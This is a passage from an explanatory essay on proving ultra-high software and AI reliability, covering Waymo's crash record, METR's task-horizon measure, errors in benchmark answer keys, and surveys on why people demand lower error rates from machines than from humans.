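Testing to this level is practical for some systems because they make few decisions and a computer can test each one quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that makes one decision a day, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 months of testing to reach the one-in-a-billion level. A flight-control program makes ten or more decisions a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

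Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very large simulated tests practical. They think the main doubt is now whether the test equipment is sound and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also deny having set any fixed limit on what engineers can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all.

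### Evidence besides testing

A developer's record can provide further evidence. Suppose a company has written ten programs with the same methods and all ten proved extremely reliable. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, the chance that the next program will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes, or about 92% here. That is encouraging, but it leaves an 8% chance that the program won't be extremely reliable, and it may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.

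They also consider mathematical proofs about a program, simple designs, and small changes to designs that already work. Proofs can be very strong, but they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may leave something out. Combining all these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them, but in their view it still falls far short of showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

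Their most practical suggestion is to design the whole system so that no program has to be that reliable. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. The £10,000 limit on the bill-paying AI works the same way.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much a small doubt matters. Imagine that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, as their makers claim, but 10% prove much worse and have one in 100. A passenger on a brand-new model doesn't know which kind it is, so the risk is

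90% × 1/10,000,000 + 10% × 1/100

or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the safety analysis was wrong, so making the claimed rate even lower would hardly help the passenger. A second, more modest argument would help a great deal. If engineers could show that even a bad model would have no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

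Safe operation also reduces the doubt. A model with one accident in 100 flights would almost certainly have one within its first 1,000. If 1,000 flights pass safely, the risk on the next falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. A model with one accident in 10,000 flights would probably complete those 1,000 flights safely, so lower accident rates take much longer to rule out. Early passengers bear the risk in the meantime, so it makes sense to start with a few closely monitored flights.

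### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis are the best current example of a company gathering such evidence in use. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American urban areas. The 94% reduction in serious crashes that Slotkin cites covered about 220 million miles, and the figure is now 95%. The numbers of crashes below follow from the company's published rates and differences:

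| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |

All these comparisons include crashes that were another driver's fault. The middle column depends on how Waymo estimated what human drivers would have done:

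1. It took police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It left out motorways, where its cars have driven relatively little.
2. It counted vehicles in crashes, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two of the drivers in the comparison group. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would have made Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.
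3. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.
4. For injuries of any severity, it assumed that police records miss 32% of human drivers' crashes, and raised the human rate to match.

The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because the 32% is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Even without it, Waymo's cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those figures probably understate its advantage.

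Chance matters more for the headline figure, which is based on only three Waymo crashes. If 58 is the right number for human drivers, the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. Waymo also labels a possible serious crash "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three could rise.

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work. They published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with results from 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the crash and mileage data and repeat the calculation. Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police records. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

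The human drivers in the main comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The comparison therefore doesn't directly test the British standard of a careful and competent driver. But even if such drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, they would have had 29 over the same distance, while Waymo had three.

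Another limit analysts have pointed out is that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

### Deaths, new software and new cities

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even that distance without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed.

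The figure for serious crashes doesn't show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the national one. Waymo had three crashes in that category, which includes fatal crashes. Its rate of fatal crashes could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the three were fatal, to about 1.1 per 100 million miles, if all were. The upper figure is almost exactly the national rate of deaths. Deaths probably fall when serious injuries do, because speeding, drinking and distraction contribute to both, but three crashes are too few to show by how much.

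Waymo researchers have also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests show that the software avoids mistakes people make, but they can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because the reconstructed crashes all came from human driving.

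Waymo's record of 271 million miles combines many software versions but includes no driving by the next one. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. Waymo replies that it tests each version before release, that recent versions drove most of the miles, and that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes in each to compare.

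How soon Waymo would notice a bad update depends on how much more dangerous the update is. Waymo reports that its cars drive roughly 4 million miles a week, and at that mileage they have had a serious crash about once every five months. A version as dangerous as the average human driver would have three or four a month, so the change would soon be obvious. A version twice as dangerous as the last one would have a serious crash about every 11 weeks, and it could run for a year before anyone could be sure that the extra crashes weren't bad luck. Minor crashes and simulations could give an earlier warning if the new fault affects them too.

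New cities bring distribution shift. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparison because the cars had driven too little there. The company now reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, or 100% fewer than human drivers, but over only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, after 67 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

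The same software has done well in four other places, which is still some evidence that it is safe in Atlanta. That evidence is stronger the more similar the cities are. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. None of its five areas gets much snow, so its results there give little idea of how its cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

### What task horizons measure

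Developers of general-purpose AI have no unit of use comparable to a mile driven, because requests range from fixing a spelling mistake to rewriting a database. METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

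In METR's 2025 study by Kwa, West and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Later models manage much longer tasks, but the 80% horizon is always shorter. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap can be wider because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some short tasks are hard for the agent.

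The curve has the form

success rate = 1/(1 + (*L*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *L* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. With *b* at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with *b* at 0.77 it is about a sixth, which covers the range in METR's study. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve and the constant failure rate that Ord proposed give these lengths:

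| Success required | Curve with *b* = 1 | Curve with *b* = 0.77 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 9 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 3.6 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The three columns differ by a factor of two at 80% and a factor of ten at 99.9%. The bottom row is not a measurement, because the curve is shaped mainly by tasks on which agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and these provide very little information about failures that happen once in 1,000 attempts.

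To test a claim of 99.9% reliability directly, METR would need about 3,000 different tasks of a given length and an agent that succeeded on all of them. Its 2025 study had 170 tasks across all lengths. Running the same tasks many times wouldn't replace the missing ones, because an agent can succeed every time on 170 tasks and still fail on a different one. A 50% horizon of a week would therefore show impressive ability, but an employer couldn't use it to decide whether to leave the agent alone with an hour of bookkeeping.

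### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even a test of 3,000 tasks would not show high reliability if some had the wrong answer marked as right. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues checked ten widely used test sets, mostly of images and text, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Tests for agents have similar faults, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

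Suppose a test has a key that is wrong on 3.3% of questions. A system that never made a mistake would score 96.7%. If a system's true error rate is *e*, and it never happens to give the wrong answer that the key expects, its measured error rate is

3.3% + 96.7% × *e*

On the test, a system that is really wrong once in 1,000 questions would appear to be wrong 3.4% of the time, and one that is really wrong once in 100 would appear to be wrong 4.3% of the time. The two would look similar even though the first makes a tenth as many mistakes.

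Researchers can improve an answer key by rechecking every question on which a strong system disagrees with it. With 3,000 questions, an expert would have to check about 100 answers, which would take a few days. But this method misses any question on which the system and the key make the same mistake, and models that learned from similar sources may share many of these mistakes. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of the agreed answers is wrong, the expert would also have to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors.

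The same difficulty remains once a chatbot is in use. A popular chatbot answers so many questions that its developer could measure even a very low error rate within days if somebody knew which answers were wrong. Car crashes leave damage and are usually reported, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it, so complaints will always undercount a chatbot's mistakes. A developer can instead have experts check a random sample of answers, but this is slow and has to be repeated after each major update.

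A narrower claim is much easier to test. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the principle that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", so developers should state exactly what they are claiming. A hospital can test whether a chatbot gives the correct maximum dose for each of the 200 drugs its wards use, but not whether it is right about medicine 99.9% of the time. Wording each dose question in 15 ways makes 3,000 questions, and a pharmacist has to check only 200 answers to verify the answer key.

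## Whether asking more of machines than of people is a bias

Suppose the hospital's test shows that the chatbot gives the wrong maximum dose once in 500 questions, and junior doctors on the same wards do so once in 200. Some patients would still want a doctor to decide. In most surveys, people say they would tolerate fewer mistakes from a machine than from a person doing the same work. This may be a prejudice that causes deaths, or people may have good reasons to expect more of machines.

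### How much more people ask

On the first day a Copenhagen hospital used an AI program to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays, the program misclassified the first patient. This led Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues to survey staff at a radiology department morning meeting, as they report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023). They asked how often human readers may make mistakes on such images, and then how often AI may. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

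The error rate that staff would accept from people was realistic, since human readers in earlier research were wrong 10–14% of the time on a similar task. The program was wrong 13% of the time in an outside test, so it was about as accurate as people but made nearly twice as many mistakes as the staff would accept from it. The survey was small and informal, and everyone answered the question about people first. The researchers also excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would narrow the gap to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI.

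A larger Swedish survey found the same tendency. In 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public. It described how well people do three medical tasks and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to get wrong. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer as emergencies:

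| | The nurse's record | Limit for AI, physicians | Limit for AI, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 100 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 patients who don't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

An AI that missed ten emergencies would fail both groups' standards, although it would catch six more than the nurse. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the results may not represent everyone. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Rasmus Arvidsson points out that an AI that never misses a disease is easy to build, because it can label everyone as sick. The limit on unnecessary referrals excludes such an AI.

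The gaps are wider for driverless cars. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, compared 549 people in South Korea with 499 in China, whose answers came partly from an earlier study, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* The method had four steps:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars.
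2. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept".
3. For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve that showed how acceptance fell as the risk rose.
4. They then compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept.

Half of the Koreans accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but only one per 450,000 from self-driving cars. That makes a ratio of about 4.5. Averaged over a range of acceptance levels, self-driving cars had to be this many times as safe:

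| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

People don't necessarily act on such answers. South Korea's road death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half the Korean respondents said they would accept from human drivers, yet Koreans still travel by car. Their answers were probably closer to wishes than to conditions for using a car.

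*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three surveys of 4,566 people in the United States. In one, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's early launch would begin. In another, with 1,925 people, half answered questions about a self-driving taxi and half about a human taxi driver. On average, they wanted the self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers and the human to be safer than 68%. The typical driver is safer than 50%, so people wanted a much better driver than that in both cases. Of the 29 percentage points between the typical driver and the self-driving taxi they would accept, 18 also applied to the human driver.

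### What people do after seeing a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster or decision maker even though algorithms generally do better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) adds a softer form, in which people prefer the human without clear evidence about which is better. This may be ordinary caution, but someone who knows the algorithm is better and still chooses the human usually gets a worse result.

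*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence, from five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people used application forms to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some first compared 15 of their own predictions with the true results, some saw a statistical model's predictions, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten predictions or for the model's, at a dollar for each one that was close enough. The model's predictions would have earned an average of $1.78, and people's own would have earned $1.38.

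People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. The result was similar when people predicted how many airline passengers departed from each American state, although their errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also held when people chose between the model's predictions and another person's.

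The participants rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the first experiment and for the larger of the two on airline passengers:

| Task | Confidence in | Saw no predictions | Saw their own and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | The model | 3.04 | 2.63 |
| | Themselves | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| Airline passengers | The model | 3.75 | 3.36 |
| | Themselves | 2.92 | 2.90 |

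The model's predictions about students were wrong by an average of 23 percentile points, so it was reasonable for anyone who had expected better to lose some confidence in it. But participants lost much less confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger errors. Even among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human.

Other researchers have found no aversion to algorithms, or a preference for them. Logg (2019) and two colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. They also pointed out that others often cite the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although those experiments were about what happens after people see an algorithm err. The two findings are compatible. In the table above, people who had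 seen no predictions trusted the model more than themselves.

Recent work is mixed too. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, and told them the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the economists. The experiment did not test whether people abandon a source that has failed. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared much less whether a person or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all which of the two checked it.

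The kind of mistake may explain some of the disagreement. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, meaning mistakes that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Blatant mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally large ones that were harder to spot. In the two experiments that also tested reactions to a person, participants avoided the person in much the same way. The researchers also directly replicated an influential earlier study and found signs that blatant mistakes contribute to the aversion there.

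If that is right, people judge other people and machines by the same rule. The rule works better for people than for machines, because a machine that makes a silly mistake may still be good at other tasks.

### The case that the gap is a bias

People who think they drive better than almost everyone will see little benefit in a car that is slightly safer than average. In a survey of 896 Americans, Shariff and colleagues found that half placed themselves at or above the 76th percentile for safe driving, where only about a quarter of drivers can be. In their larger survey, the typical answer was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent. This second result is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because most drivers can have fewer crashes than average if a few have a great many. For example, if 90% of drivers have half the average crash rate, each of them could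 truthfully say that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they do.

People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more from self-driving cars, but one belief may not cause the other. In the survey of 1,925 people, the researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, and used driving as an example. These participants put themselves at the 61st percentile on average, and the others put themselves at the 73rd. They also lowered their standard for human taxi drivers, but not measurably for self-driving cars. Overrating their own skill may help explain why people want a driver who is better than average, but it doesn't seem to explain why they want a machine to be better still.

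Unequal attention is a more likely cause. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much coverage as the one involving a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of an example. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of people too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after the Uber crash. The polls don't show that the crash caused the rise.

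People also react strongly when something that is supposed to protect them does harm. In a 2003 experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Out of 10,000 people, the first vaccine leaves 200 unprotected, while the second leaves 100 unprotected and harms one. Choosing the first makes sense only if the harm from the vaccine is at least 100 times as bad as being unprotected. People may react the same way when a self-driving car crashes after its maker has advertised it as a safety device.

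Another cause may be a mistaken belief about how machines work. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid an algorithm's advice because they assume, often wrongly, that it can't learn from its mistakes. But they are sometimes right. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that American regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form, so the program reads the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one.

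### Double standards about explanations

Philosophers have discussed this double standard mostly in relation to explanations. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often expect algorithms to be more transparent than human decision makers. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime, and nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. Her reasons may not even be the real causes of her decision, since people are often wrong about why they did something. Zerilli and colleagues thought an algorithm should generally have to give the same kind of reasons as a person, not a full account of its inner workings.

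A missed tumour does a patient the same harm whether a person or a program missed it. Anyone who wants the program to have a lower error rate than the person therefore needs a reason other than that harm.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, go further and defend a double standard in the machine's favour. At the Copenhagen hospital, for example, if radiologists misread 11% of knee X-rays and the program misreads 13%, using the program means 20 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, none of them life-threatening. Those mistakes could be worth accepting if the radiologists used the time saved to catch more serious diseases on other scans.

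### One flaw in every copy

In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said they would forgive a radiologist who missed a cancer more readily than an AI that did. Most expected technology not to make mistakes, but two gave the better reason that a faulty program could make the same mistake wherever hospitals use it, while a radiologist who has a bad day misses a few cancers.

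Human drivers and self-driving cars can crash equally often but cause different amounts of harm. In a hypothetical city with 10,000 cars, human drivers have about one serious crash a day. Self-driving cars have none for 999 days, and on the thousandth a faulty update makes one car in ten crash. Both average about one crash a day, but the city's hospitals can treat one injured driver a day and not 1,000 at once.

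This is a reason for a stricter limit on failures that could happen everywhere at once. Controlling how updates reach the cars would help even more. If the company sends the update to 100 cars first, about ten of them crash and it can withdraw the update. That prevents 99% of the crashes without improving the software. Hospitals can limit the damage from a shared blind spot by checking a sample of the program's results, or by having a second reader who tends to make different mistakes.

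### Nobody to punish

When a careless surgeon harms a patient, a court or a medical regulator can punish her. Punishment acknowledges the wrong done to the patient and gives other surgeons a reason to be careful, but nobody can punish a program in a way that matters to it.

Lowering the program's error rate doesn't solve this problem, because the victim of a very rare mistake still has nobody to hold responsible. The victim needs a person or company that has to answer for the mistake and pay compensation, which is what negligence and product liability law are meant to provide. Deterrence doesn't justify a stricter limit for the program either. The human error rate already reflects whatever care the threat of punishment produces, so setting a stricter limit for that reason would count deterrence twice.

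Patients seem to want this too. Ploug and colleagues (2021) found that the Danish public's highest priority for medical AI was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by explanations of the AI's advice and tests for discrimination. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% did not. Making the doctor responsible is fair only if she has a real chance to catch the AI's mistakes. If her hospital gives her 20 seconds to approve each result, she will take the blame for errors that the hospital and the developer could have prevented more easily.

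### Risks that people did not choose

Pedestrians have to share the street with driverless taxis even if they never choose to ride in one. People generally accept less risk from things that are new or beyond their control, and Liu and colleagues think this partly explains their results.

Pedestrians didn't choose to share the street with human drivers either. If driverless cars would hit fewer of them, lack of consent is not a reason to keep the more dangerous drivers. Lack of consent is a strong objection when a machine adds to somebody's risk for other people's benefit, as in the earlier example in which car passengers became safer and cyclists less safe. In such a case, a regulator could set a separate, stricter limit on harm to cyclists and require the companies that profit to compensate those who are hurt.

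Offering people a choice, where possible, may be better than lowering the limit. A clinic can let a patient ask for a human reader, as long as it tells her how often the human and the machine make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) also found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, though their changes don't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

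### Doubts about the safety figures

People may also demand a large safety margin because they don't believe the maker's numbers. Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and said in both cases that the safety record matched the average human driver's. Students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car. Lower trust in the car fitted the data as an explanation, but greater fear of it did not.

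Distrust can justify quite a large margin. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a company's figures are badly wrong and that its car is really 20 times as dangerous as it claims. If the company claims that the car is exactly as safe as a human driver, the risk you should expect, compared with a human driver's, is

90% × 1 + 10% × 20 = 2.9

The company would have to claim that its car was 2.9 times as safe as a human driver before you should expect the two to be equally safe. That is a large part of the four-to-fivefold margin in the surveys, and it requires no prejudice against machines. But it justifies demanding a lower claimed error rate only while the claim is in doubt. Independent tests and a long public record, like Waymo's 271 million miles, should make the margin smaller.

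### Faults that a maker can fix

People forgive many human mistakes because nobody could easily have prevented them. A radiologist at the end of a night shift can't decide to be less tired, although her hospital could change the rota. A developer that finds a fault in its program can often fix it and then distribute the fix to every copy.

Suppose radiologists miss ten tumours in every 100 and a program misses six, two of them because of a fault that its developer could repair in a month. The developer can't excuse those two by pointing out that radiologists do worse. Under the British rule on reasonably practicable precautions, the developer would normally have to make the repair. The limit for the next version should therefore be four missed tumours in every 100. A hospital that waited for that version would miss ten in every 100 during the month instead of six.
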